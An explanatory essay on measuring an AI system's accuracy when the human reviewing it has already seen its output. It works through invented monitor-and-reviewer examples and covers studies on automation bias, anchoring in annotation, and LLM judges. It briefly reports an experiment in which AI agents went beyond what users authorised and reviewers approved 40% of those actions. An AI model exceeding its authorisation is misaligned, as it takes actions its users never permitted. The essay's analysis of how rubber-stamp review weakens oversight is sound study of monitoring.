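# Measuring an AI's accuracy when the human who judges it has seen its output

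## Truth, reference standard and reviewer: the quantities involved

People often oversee an AI system by reviewing its output. The system proposes something, such as a diagnosis or a command to run, and a person approves or corrects it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this real-time oversight, because the person can change or stop a single output before it does harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects the errors in an AI-generated report. Each review also leaves a record. Organisations use these records to count how often reviewers accepted the AI's output, and they take the result as a measure of the AI's accuracy.

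Suppose reviewers agreed with an AI in 96% of cases. If the reviewers never made mistakes, the AI's accuracy would also be 96%. But reviewers do make mistakes, and because these reviewers saw the AI's answer before giving their own, some of their mistakes may come from accepting the AI's. The 96% therefore depends on the AI's accuracy, the reviewers' skill and how readily they accept the AI's answers, and we can't separate the three from that percentage alone.

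### Where the problem arises

AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, commonly ask the user's permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high rate isn't a problem in itself, but Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users approve by reflex. When the agent asks them to approve a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

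Researchers who need labelled text often have a language model propose labels and people correct them. They then treat the corrected labels as the truth when they score models, sometimes including the model that proposed them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how this affects GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases found with the share of flags that are right. GPT-4 averaged .47 against labels that people made without help, and the same model averaged .79 against labels that people made after seeing GPT's suggestions. The tasks were subjective, so it is hard to say which set of labels was closer to the truth.

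In radiology, the AI's result may be on screen while the radiologist writes the report that later serves as the truth for checking the AI. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe and found that comparing AI results with the written report was the most common way of monitoring, though ten of the 16 had no ongoing monitoring yet. The American College of Radiology (ACR) makes this comparison through a national registry called Assess-AI. Its dashboard plots each facility's concordance rate, the share of cases where AI and report agree, against the national rate (*Assess-AI Report User Guide*, 2025). A language model extracts the findings from the reports, and ACR calls these findings "surrogate ground truth" in its *Assess-AI FAQs* because no radiologist annotated them. That caveat covers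 mistakes in reading the report, but not whether the radiologist had already seen the AI's result when writing it.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, are more explicit about the difficulty. They tested a monitoring dashboard at two British hospital trusts, where readers clicked "Accept" or "Reject" on the AI's reading of chest X-rays. At one trust, acceptance rose over ten sessions. The researchers concluded that, without ground truth, they could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good tool or had developed automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine over one's own judgment.

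### The AI against the truth

Suppose an AI monitor screens 200,000 actions by AI agents to flag the ones that break a rule. Of these actions, 10,000 are real violations and 190,000 are harmless. These figures are invented, so we know the true counts, which real logs don't provide.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 8,000 | 9,500 | 17,500 |
| AI clears | 2,000 | 180,500 | 182,500 |
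| Total | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true positives (here, real violations) that a judge flags, where the judge may be the AI or a person. The monitor flags 8,000 of 10,000, so its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of true negatives (here, harmless actions) that a judge clears: 180,500 of 190,000, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly positive, in this case 5%. Overall accuracy follows from the other three:

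$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9425$$

So the monitor is right 94.25% of the time, but a monitor that cleared every action would be right 95% of the time and catch nothing. When positives are rare, overall accuracy is not very informative without sensitivity and specificity.

The table's columns depend on the truth, and in practice somebody has to supply a stand-in for it. This stand-in, called the reference standard, is whatever the evaluator treats as the truth when calculating accuracy. Medicine uses the term more strictly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), reserves it for the best available method of establishing whether the condition is present, and adds that a reference standard takes no account of the result of the test under evaluation. A reviewer who has seen the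 AI's answer fails that last requirement, however expert they are. If the comparison method does not qualify, the FDA wants the results of the same calculations reported as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. The different names stop readers from mistaking a figure about agreement for one about correctness.

Two judges' answers are conditionally independent if, once the truth of a case is known, one judge's answer doesn't help predict the other's. Competent judges who meet this condition will still agree often, because both are usually right, but they have no further tendency to agree, and in particular no further tendency to fail on the same cases. If the monitor and a reviewer each miss 20% of violations and their misses are conditionally independent, both will miss the same 4% of violations (0.20 × 0.20).

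In a worked example in the FDA guidance, a new test and an older comparison method are both used on 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test misses 7 of the 51 and the older method misses 11. If the misses were independent, they would overlap in one or two people (7 × 11 / 51 is about 1.5), but they overlap in six. The older method therefore misses six of the seven cases that the new test misses, but only five of the 44 that the new test finds. Neither method uses the other's result, but errors can still cluster because some cases are hard for everybody. A reviewer who looks at the AI's answer first adds another cause.

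### Three accuracies

When an AI's output goes to a human reviewer, "accuracy" can refer to three things. The AI's accuracy is how often its output is right before any review. The reviewer's accuracy is how often the reviewer's judgment is right, which may differ between a blind judgment, made without knowledge of the AI's output, and an influenced judgment, made after seeing it. The accuracy of the final decision is how often the action the organisation takes is right.

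People confuse these partly because the reviewer's verdict is often the final decision, though it doesn't have to be. For example, an organisation that blocks an action whenever either the AI or a blind reviewer flags it will stop more violations than either would alone, but it will also block more harmless actions.

Evaluators in other fields measure the three separately. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), written for software that marks suspicious spots on medical images, treats the device's standalone performance and that of clinicians who use it as matters for separate studies. It also lists when the marks appear, during the first reading or only for a second one, as a factor that may affect the clinicians. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares "human-alone, human-with-AI, and AI-alone" as three decision-makers,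 each with its own error rates.

The agreement rate on a dashboard is none of these. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with auditing a model's answers, sets out how it relates to the AI's accuracy. Let θ be the share of the AI's answers that are correct, s the share of correct answers that the human marks as correct, and α the share of wrong answers that the human also marks as correct. The share marked correct overall is then

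$$r = s\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{r-\alpha}{s-\alpha}.$$

The dashboard shows r but not s or α, which an evaluator also needs to calculate θ, the quantity of interest. When the reviewer corrects everything they reject, 1 − α is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects.

In the earlier example, the dashboard shows 96%. If the reviewers accept 99% of the AI's correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones, the AI is right 96.8% of the time. If they instead accept 90% of its wrong answers, it is right 66.7% of the time. If they accept 96% of both correct and wrong answers, s equals α, so the formula divides by zero and the dashboard shows 96% however accurate the AI is.

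In practice, α varies and can be substantial. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment with AI agents that sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) that permission prompts showed them.

### Adding the reviewer to the example

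Suppose a human reviewer gives a verdict on each of the 200,000 actions, and that verdict is final. For simplicity, assume the unaided reviewer has the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (95%) as the monitor, and that their errors are independent given the truth. If the reviewer judges the actions without seeing the monitor's output, the verdicts are as follows.

| Blind reviewer | Both flag | AI only flags | Reviewer only flags | Both clear |
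|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 6,400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Harmless actions | 475 | 9,025 | 9,025 | 171,475 |
| All actions | 6,875 | 10,625 | 10,625 | 171,875 |

Each entry is the product of the two judges' probabilities and the number of cases. Both judges flag a violation with probability 0.80 × 0.80, which gives 6,400 out of 10,000, and both flag a harmless action with probability 0.05 × 0.05, which gives 475 out of 190,000. A real organisation would see only the bottom row. The judges agree on 178,750 cases (the concordant cases) and disagree on the other 21,250 (the discordant cases), so the agreement rate is 89.4%.

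Suppose next that the reviewer sees the monitor's verdict first. The simplest way to represent its influence is a copying rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer adopts the verdict without judging the case. In all other cases the reviewer judges exactly as before. This model is crude because it leaves out reviewers who are only nudged by the verdict, who copy more when the case is hard, or who contradict the monitor on principle. How people actually behave is an empirical question. But the model adds only one parameter, which makes the effect of copying easy to see.

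At a copying rate of 60%, the reviewer copies the AI's answer in 6,375 of the 10,625 cases that only the AI would have flagged, so both flag them. The reviewer also copies the AI's answer in 6,375 of the cases that only the reviewer would have flagged, so both clear them. Copying changes nothing in cases where the two would have agreed.

| Reviewer copies in 60% of cases | Both flag | AI only flags | Reviewer only flags | Both clear |
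|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 7,360 | 640 | 640 | 1,360 |
| Harmless actions | 5,890 | 3,610 | 3,610 | 176,890 |
| All actions | 13,250 | 4,250 | 4,250 | 178,250 |

Agreement has risen from 89.4% to 95.75%, which rounds to the dashboard's 96%. The monitor has not changed, and the reviewer is no more accurate than before. They still flag 8,000 of the 10,000 violations (7,360 + 640) and clear 180,500 of the 190,000 harmless actions. Both monitor and reviewer are still right 94.25% of the time. The reviewer's accuracy stayed the same because the two were equally accurate to begin with. Copying would have raised it if the monitor had been more accurate than the reviewer and lowered it if the monitor had been less accurate, but agreement would have risen in both cases.

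Ben-Michael and colleagues found something similar in a real court. They analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw a risk-scoring instrument's recommendation in some hearings, picked at random, and not in others. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 75.5% when the judge had, a rise of about 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. The judge's misclassification rate did not change. Part of the truth was missing, since nobody learns what a person held to cash bail would have done if released without it, but random assignment let the researchers estimate the difference between the two error rates without knowing either rate.

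Under the copying model, a rise from 69.9% to 75.5% corresponds to a copying rate of about 19%, though the standard error makes this estimate imprecise. The model also predicts a slight loss of accuracy, because the instrument on its own tended to do worse than the judge, but a loss that small could easily go undetected in fewer than 2,000 hearings.

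## How seeing the AI's answer changes the reviewer's judgment

The 60% copying rate in the example was an assumption, and the estimate of about 19% from Dane County describes one judge in one court. Other researchers have studied how people respond to suggestions when labelling text, parsing sentences and reading scans, mostly by comparing work done with and without the suggestions. People's answers usually move towards the suggestion they saw, but the size of the shift varies a great deal, and the answers only sometimes improve.

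### Four kinds of bias

Four terms used in this subject are easy to confuse. Incorporation bias and diagnostic review bias are faults in how a study determines the correct answer. Anchoring and automation bias are human tendencies that help explain why those faults matter.

Incorporation bias arises when the result under evaluation is part of the reference standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study of how well scans detect a malfunctioning shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. An evaluation of an AI monitor would have the same problem if the review software recorded the monitor's verdict as final whenever the reviewer left it untouched. Those cases would count as agreement even if nobody had looked at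 them.

Diagnostic review bias arises when the person who establishes the truth interprets separate evidence while knowing the result under evaluation. Pavlou and colleagues point to a comparison of Doppler ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination of the veins, in which the X-ray readers may have known the ultrasound results. A reader who knows the ultrasound was positive may search the X-ray harder for signs of disease. Similarly, a reviewer may read an agent's full log because the monitor flagged an action. The log is separate evidence, but the flag affects how closely the reviewer reads it.

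Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a value they have just seen, even a meaningless one. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one, as Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

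Automation bias occurs only with machines and depends on how much people trust them. It leads reviewers to make errors of omission, such as clearing a violation because the monitor didn't flag it, and errors of commission, such as blocking a harmless action because the monitor flagged it. Anchoring can cause both errors too, but it doesn't require a machine, so researchers can partly separate the two biases by hiding where a suggestion came from.

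### When the suggestion ends up in the reference standard

Linguists ran into this problem long before chatbots. To build large collections of grammatically analysed sentences, they had software propose an analysis and people correct it. The team behind one such collection, the Penn Treebank, reported in 1993 that correcting the software's output was faster than working from scratch and that it raised annotators' agreement on word classes from 92.8% to 96.5%. But annotators who start from the same draft will agree more often even if the draft is wrong.

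Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested how accuracy scores change when the human judge has seen the program's output. They used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and two parsers, which are programs that work out the grammar of a sentence. They produced three sets of labels for each sentence. One person labelled the sentence from scratch and a second checked the result, a third corrected the Turbo parser's output, and a fourth corrected the RBG parser's output. The researchers did not tell the people correcting a draft whether it came from a person or a program. They then scored both parsers against each set of labels, using the percentage of words for which a parser gave both the right grammatical relation and the right word to attach it to.

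| Reference standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Labels made by people | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Labels corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Labels corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, tie on the human-made labels, but each clearly beats the other on the labels that reviewers made by correcting its output. Turbo can't be both better and worse than RBG on the same sentences, so at least one set of corrected labels must be biased toward the parser whose output was corrected. This follows even if we don't know the correct grammar of any sentence. The reviewers didn't know which drafts came from a machine, so the bias looks like anchoring and is unlikely to come from trust in machines.

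*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows the same thing with language models. The researchers recruited 410 crowdworkers. In the main part of the study, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19, choosing from 20 themes, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw GPT-4's choices as "suggested tags", as suggested tags "from AI", or already highlighted on the form. Majorities in the unaided group chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw them, depending on the presentation. The results differed so little between presentations that it can't have mattered much whether the annotators knew the tags came from an AI.

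Taking a majority vote of five annotators doesn't remove this influence, because they all saw the same suggestion, and it can magnify the effect. Suppose each annotator, working independently, would choose a suggested label 45% of the time. A majority of the five would then choose it 41% of the time. If seeing the suggestion raises each annotator's figure by 25 percentage points, to 70%, the majority's figure rises by 43 points, to 84%.

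The formula for the F1 score explains the rise from .47 to .79 mentioned earlier. For a given label, let TP be the number of cases that both the model and the reference standard mark, FP the number that only the model marks, and FN the number that only the reference standard marks. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The score rises when annotators adopt a label that only the model would have chosen, because a false positive becomes a true positive. It also rises when they drop a label that the model didn't choose, because this removes a false negative. GPT-4's labels stayed the same throughout, so the whole rise came from changes in the annotators' labels. For one theme, trust in community organisations, the score rose from .28 to .82.

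The invented monitor shows that such scores can be too low or too high. Its F1 score is .58 when measured against the truth. It is only .39 against the blind reviewer, because the reviewer's own mistakes count against the monitor, and .76 against the reviewer who copies 60% of the time. The true score lies between the two measured ones, but someone who had only those two could not tell where.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what the annotators seemed to find in the conversations. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators found a speaker basing vaccine decisions on data in four excerpts, compared with 19 when annotators had seen the suggestions. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers but did no better on questions that checked their understanding of the task.

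*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found a large shift among four specialists in international policy, although experts may be harder to influence than crowdworkers. The specialists assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, each working on one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's topics in view. Their average agreement with GPT-4 rose from 43.9% to 71.5%. These figures are values of kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, and not raw agreement rates. All four specialists agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its topics, but the increase ranged from under 3 points to more than 55. The average is only a rough guide because there were so few specialists and each read different transcripts in the two conditions.

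The specialists also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. They may have read less carefully, or GPT-4 may have saved them work. The crowdworkers saved no time, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

Not everyone finds a large effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check a model's labels for the emotions that Polish texts might evoke, and agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. When the annotators worked without seeing the labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. Two annotators are too few to establish that the influence was small. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label what texts reveal about their writers or speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after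 recording their own judgments.

### When the suggestion is wrong

Identifying themes and emotions is partly a matter of interpretation, so two careful people can label the same passage differently without either being mistaken. A label that an annotator adopts from GPT-4 may be as defensible as the one they would have chosen alone. The labelling experiments therefore show that a model's score depends on what the annotators saw, but they can't show that the annotators accepted errors. Researchers need tasks with known answers to test that.

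In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. In fact the researchers had written the suggestions themselves, with deliberate errors, and had correct answers from experts. Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved mistyped digits, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong place in the table, and only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the AI makes.

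About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between participants may have contributed.

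A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. But participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after each rejection. They therefore missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Many review tools also make rejecting more work, by requiring an explanation for it when approving takes one click.

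The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. People who extracted the figures themselves might have made some of the same conceptual errors, so we can't attribute every missed error to the AI's influence.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with an AI's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Two senior neuroradiologists had agreed on the correct answer for every scan.

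| Readers (three in each group) | Certain that a falsely marked spot was harmless, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Only the change among the least experienced readers was statistically significant. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these false findings instead of 9. These recommendations are errors of commission with consequences for patients. Yet the same readers benefited most from the AI. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the sensitivity of all nine radiologists together rose from 88% to 97%. The researchers had shown the readers five correct AI findings beforehand and told them to look at the AI's markings first, so the influence may be weaker where radiologists look at the scan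 first.

Two of the radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel compelled to follow up a finding that the AI had marked even if they doubted it. A reviewer's recorded verdict can therefore match the AI's output even when the reviewer disagrees with it.

### Do reviewers move because the AI is right?

An AI's answer can contain useful information. It may point out a small aneurysm that the radiologist had overlooked, and a radiologist who looks again and agrees has been persuaded by evidence. If seeing the answer affected reviewers only in this way, their judgments would be more accurate than judgments made without seeing it, and would make a better reference standard.

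To see how persuasion differs from copying, separate the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. As before, let *s* be the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer accepts and α the share of its wrong answers. Write *s*₀ and α₀ for the shares with which a blind reviewer would happen to agree. Under a copying rate *c*,

$$s = s_0 + c\,(1-s_0), \qquad \alpha = \alpha_0 + c\,(1-\alpha_0).$$

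In the running example, the blind reviewer agrees with 94.4% of the monitor's correct verdicts and 7.6% of its wrong ones. At a copying rate of 60%, these figures rise to 97.7% and 63.0%. Agreement with correct verdicts changes little because it was already high, but the share of wrong verdicts the reviewer catches falls from 92% to 37%. Persuasion by good evidence would instead raise *s* and leave α roughly unchanged. The AI's mistakes are therefore the most informative cases, and a researcher needs to know which verdicts are wrong and how often an unaided reviewer would have made the same mistakes.

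*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* and the experiment by Choi and colleagues had unaided groups but no established correct answers, so their results fit either explanation. Beck and colleagues had correct answers but no unaided group. The aneurysm study had both, and its inexperienced readers became more suspicious of harmless spots when they saw the AI's output. The AI was wrong about those spots, so its accuracy can't explain the change.

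In the parser experiment, Berzak and colleagues also had a fifth person compare the competing labels for each sentence without knowing where they came from. On the question of which word another word attaches to, these judges preferred the human-made label in 64% of its disagreements with the labels corrected from the Turbo parser's output, and in 61% of its disagreements with those corrected from the RBG parser's. If reviewers had accepted the parsers' answers because these were better, the judges should have preferred the corrected labels. The preference for the human-made label was about 78% where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave, and 58% where both parsers had given the same answer, so reviewers had evidently let through mistakes peculiar to one parser. The judges had trained alongside the annotators, however, and may have shared their habits.

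The best evidence for the objection comes from breast screening. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists assess mammograms from 758 women, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Half of the women were diagnosed with cancer within two years, according to a cancer registry. After seeing the AI's result, the radiologists withdrew 168 of their earlier suspicions, and 111 of those withdrawals (66%) were correct. Withdrawing suspicions at random would have been correct about 28% of the time, because 28% of the mammograms they had flagged without AI came from healthy women.

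This still doesn't show that the readers weighed the AI's answer, because copying a good AI also produces mostly correct changes. A rough calculation from the study's totals suggests that if the readers had dropped every suspicion the AI had not also flagged, between 48% and 69% of those changes would have been correct. The actual figure, 66%, falls within that range.

The readers withdrew 161 of 416 mild suspicions (39%) but only 7 of 156 stronger ones (4%), which is a better sign that they used their own judgment. The difference may be partly because the AI also flagged more of the obvious cancers. Still, it suggests that people defer most when they are unsure, which the simple copying model leaves out.

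Deferring to the AI had mixed results. After discussion between the readers, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%, and total correct decisions rose from 562 to 610. But they missed 39 cancers they had found without AI and found only 16 they had missed before, so they recalled 23 fewer women with cancer. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between readings, because no group read the mammograms twice without AI.

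The objection is partly right. People do gain information from an AI's answer, but seeing it also leads them to accept some of its mistakes. Even sensible deference makes the AI's accuracy harder to measure. When a reviewer can't decide about a case and knows that the monitor is usually right, going along with it probably improves the decision, but adds no new evidence about whether the monitor was right in that case.

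### A second AI as the reviewer

Replacing the human with another AI does not avoid the problem if the second AI sees the first one's answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on 441 messages that a compliance classifier had sorted into three categories, using labels from people as the truth. The classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. When GPT-4.1 judged these 222 messages without the classifier's label, it gave the correct label in 21.6% of cases. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, presented as an earlier judgment, this fell to 11.3%. Telling GPT-4.1 only that the case was a revision had almost no effect (23.0%).

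The classifier's mistakes might have been plausible, so the researchers also took 219 messages it had classified correctly and gave each a random wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw the wrong labels. It switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without them. A random label has no merit that could persuade anyone. However, GPT-4.1 could not have known that the labels were random, and giving some weight to an earlier judgment is not unreasonable in itself.

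Seeing a numerical score had a similar effect. The researchers asked eight models, all released before 2026, to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes showing them a low earlier score that was in fact random. Seven of the eight gave lower scores on average when they saw the earlier score. The drop was 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.4 for GPT-4.1, but close to zero for two of the Llama models.

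An instruction to ignore the earlier judgment stopped GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the messages from falling, but it did not help in a test with numerical scores. In that test, asking the model to reason step by step before scoring made the effect of the earlier judgment larger. Leaving the earlier judgment out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable.

Hiding the classifier's label from GPT-4.1 does not make the two models' errors independent. Without seeing the label, GPT-4.1 still gave the same wrong answer in 65.8% of the 222 cases that the classifier got wrong.

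## When agreement is evidence of correctness

Two judges can agree on a wrong answer whether or not one has seen the other's output. GPT-4.1 repeated many of the classifier's mistakes without seeing its labels, while the reviewer who copies the monitor repeats its mistakes because they have seen its output. The FDA guidance warns, "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." Agreement can still be good evidence that an answer is right, but how good depends on something that a review log doesn't record.

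1. A reviewer's approval supports the AI's answer only to the extent that the reviewer was more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one.
2. Reviewers who have seen the answer sometimes approve it because it was in front of them, and would then have approved a wrong answer too.
3. The log contains what reviewers did with the answers they saw. It doesn't contain what they would have done if those answers had been wrong.
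4. So the log alone can't tell us how strongly an approval supports the AI's answer.

The first premise is ordinary probability theory. The second is empirical, and the experiments described above support it, although they differ on how often it happens. The step from the third premise to the conclusion is easier to doubt, because a log of 200,000 reviews, including thousands of corrections, seems like it should be enough to tell how readily the reviewer objects.

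### How much an approval is worth

The strength of an approval as evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{AI right})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{AI wrong})} = \frac{s}{\alpha},$$

where *s* and α are, as before, the shares of the AI's right and wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. An approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by this number, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were and the approval is no evidence at all.

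In the running example, the ratio differs between the monitor's flags and its clearances. A blind reviewer flags 80% of violations and 5% of harmless actions, so a blind reviewer's agreement with a flag has a ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. If the reviewer copies at rate *c*, the ratio is

$$\frac{c + (1-c)\times 0.80}{c + (1-c)\times 0.05},$$

which at 60% copying is 0.92/0.62, or about 1.5. For clearances, the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 with a blind reviewer and 0.98/0.68, or about 1.4, at 60% copying.

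| Monitor's verdict | Right before review | Right if a blind reviewer agrees | Right if the copying reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45.7% | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| Clearance | 98.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Copying weakens agreement as evidence most for flags. When a flag is slightly more likely wrong than right, a blind reviewer's agreement makes it almost certainly right, while the copying reviewer's agreement barely changes the odds. Much lower copying rates also weaken the evidence. At 10%, the ratio for flags drops from 16 to 5.7, because the reviewer approves 14.5% of false flags instead of 5%.

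Since *s* can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/α. In the permission experiment, participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Even if they had approved every legitimate action, an approval would have multiplied the odds that an action was legitimate by at most about 2.5.

Copying makes a reviewer's approval weaker evidence that the AI is right, but an objection remains equally strong evidence that the AI is wrong. The reviewer objects only when judging the case, so copying makes objections rarer by the same factor, 1 − *c*, whether the AI is right or wrong, and the factor cancels from the likelihood ratio. At any copying rate below 100%, overturning a flag multiplies the odds that the action is harmless by 4.75, and overriding a clearance multiplies the odds of a violation by 16.

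An objection still doesn't prove the monitor wrong. Of the 4,250 actions that the monitor cleared but the copying reviewer flags, 3,610 are harmless. Violations are so rare that most such flags are mistaken even when the evidence behind them is fairly strong. In *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, Liu, Wang and He (2026) reviewed studies that compared AI treatment recommendations with the decisions of hospital cancer boards. Agreement ranged from 62% to 76%. They caution against treating agreement as a measure of correctness, because boards make mistakes and sometimes overruled an AI for good reasons that were missing from its input, such as a patient's other illnesses.

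Philosophers have studied a version of this problem involving experts and their followers. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate it with a student who checks his answer to a maths exercise against those of three equally able classmates. Two give the same answer and the third gives a different one, but one of the two copied from the other. The copied answer adds no evidence for the majority's answer. Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that when we could have predicted with certainty that several people would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of their beliefs alone.

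That claim depends on agreement being certain, not just very likely. A flawless blind reviewer will almost always agree with a monitor that is right 99.9% of the time, but each agreement still proves that the monitor was right in that case, because the reviewer would never agree with an error.

Alves and Posselt also report the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that two experts who rely on the same book can together support a claim better than either does alone, because each also draws on their own expertise. The copying reviewer likewise depends only partly on the monitor, and the ratio of 1.5 is weak but above 1. However, the reviewer has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones when not copying. A reviewer who copied 60% of the time and tossed a coin otherwise would also depend only partly on the monitor, but the ratio would be exactly 1.

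### Three worlds with the same log

A log of reviewed verdicts gives four counts: cases flagged by both the AI and the reviewer, by only the AI, by only the reviewer, and by neither. The counts add up to a known total, so only three can vary freely. The copying model has six unknowns (the prevalence, the copying rate, and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge), so the counts can't in general determine them all.

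Another set of results doesn't automatically help. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses patients who take the same test for bowel cancer twice and then have a reference test. The three results can combine in eight ways, which gives seven free counts, too few to estimate the 13 unknowns that arise if any two results may share errors. The reviewers therefore had to add assumptions, including one that the reference test's errors were independent of the other test's.

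In the log that the copying reviewer produced, the monitor and the reviewer both flag 13,250 actions, only the monitor flags 4,250, only the reviewer flags 4,250, and both clear 178,250. Each column below describes a scenario that would produce these counts, give or take rounding.

| | Running example | No copying | Random monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | 60% | 0% | 73.4% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 9.3% | 8.75% |
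| Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 84.4% | 8.75% |
| Monitor's specificity | 95% | 99% | 91.25% |
| Reviewer's own sensitivity | 80% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Reviewer's own specificity | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Monitor's accuracy | 94.25% | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| Violations that both clear | 1,360 | 455 | 11,719 |

Without copying, the two judges agree in 95.75% of cases because both are good and their errors are independent. The likelihood ratio for an approved flag is about 84, and nearly everything that both judges flag is a violation. The random monitor flags 8.75% of actions regardless of what they are. Its reviewer would make no mistakes working alone, but copies the monitor so often that two-thirds of the violations go through. An approved flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, similar to the one in the running example.

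Any statistic calculated from these four counts, including kappa, has the same value in all three worlds. With a thousand times as many reviews, the analyst would know the four proportions more precisely, but they would still fit all three worlds. The FDA guidance likewise states that adding subjects to a biased study does nothing to reduce the bias.

In practice, someone would probably open a few of the random monitor's flags and notice that they make no sense. But that person would be making new judgments, which add information that wasn't in the log.

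### Two biases that pull in opposite directions

Suppose the organisation treats the reviewer's verdicts as the truth anyway and calculates the monitor's sensitivity as the share of the reviewer's flags that the monitor also raised. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calls this "apparent" sensitivity to distinguish it from true sensitivity.

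With the blind reviewer, the monitor's apparent sensitivity is 6,875/17,500, or 39.3%, less than half the true 80%. The reviewer's 17,500 flags include 9,500 harmless actions. The monitor correctly clears 95% of these, but each one it clears is counted as a missed violation. This bias is severe when violations are rare, because even a reviewer with high specificity then raises many false flags for each real violation.

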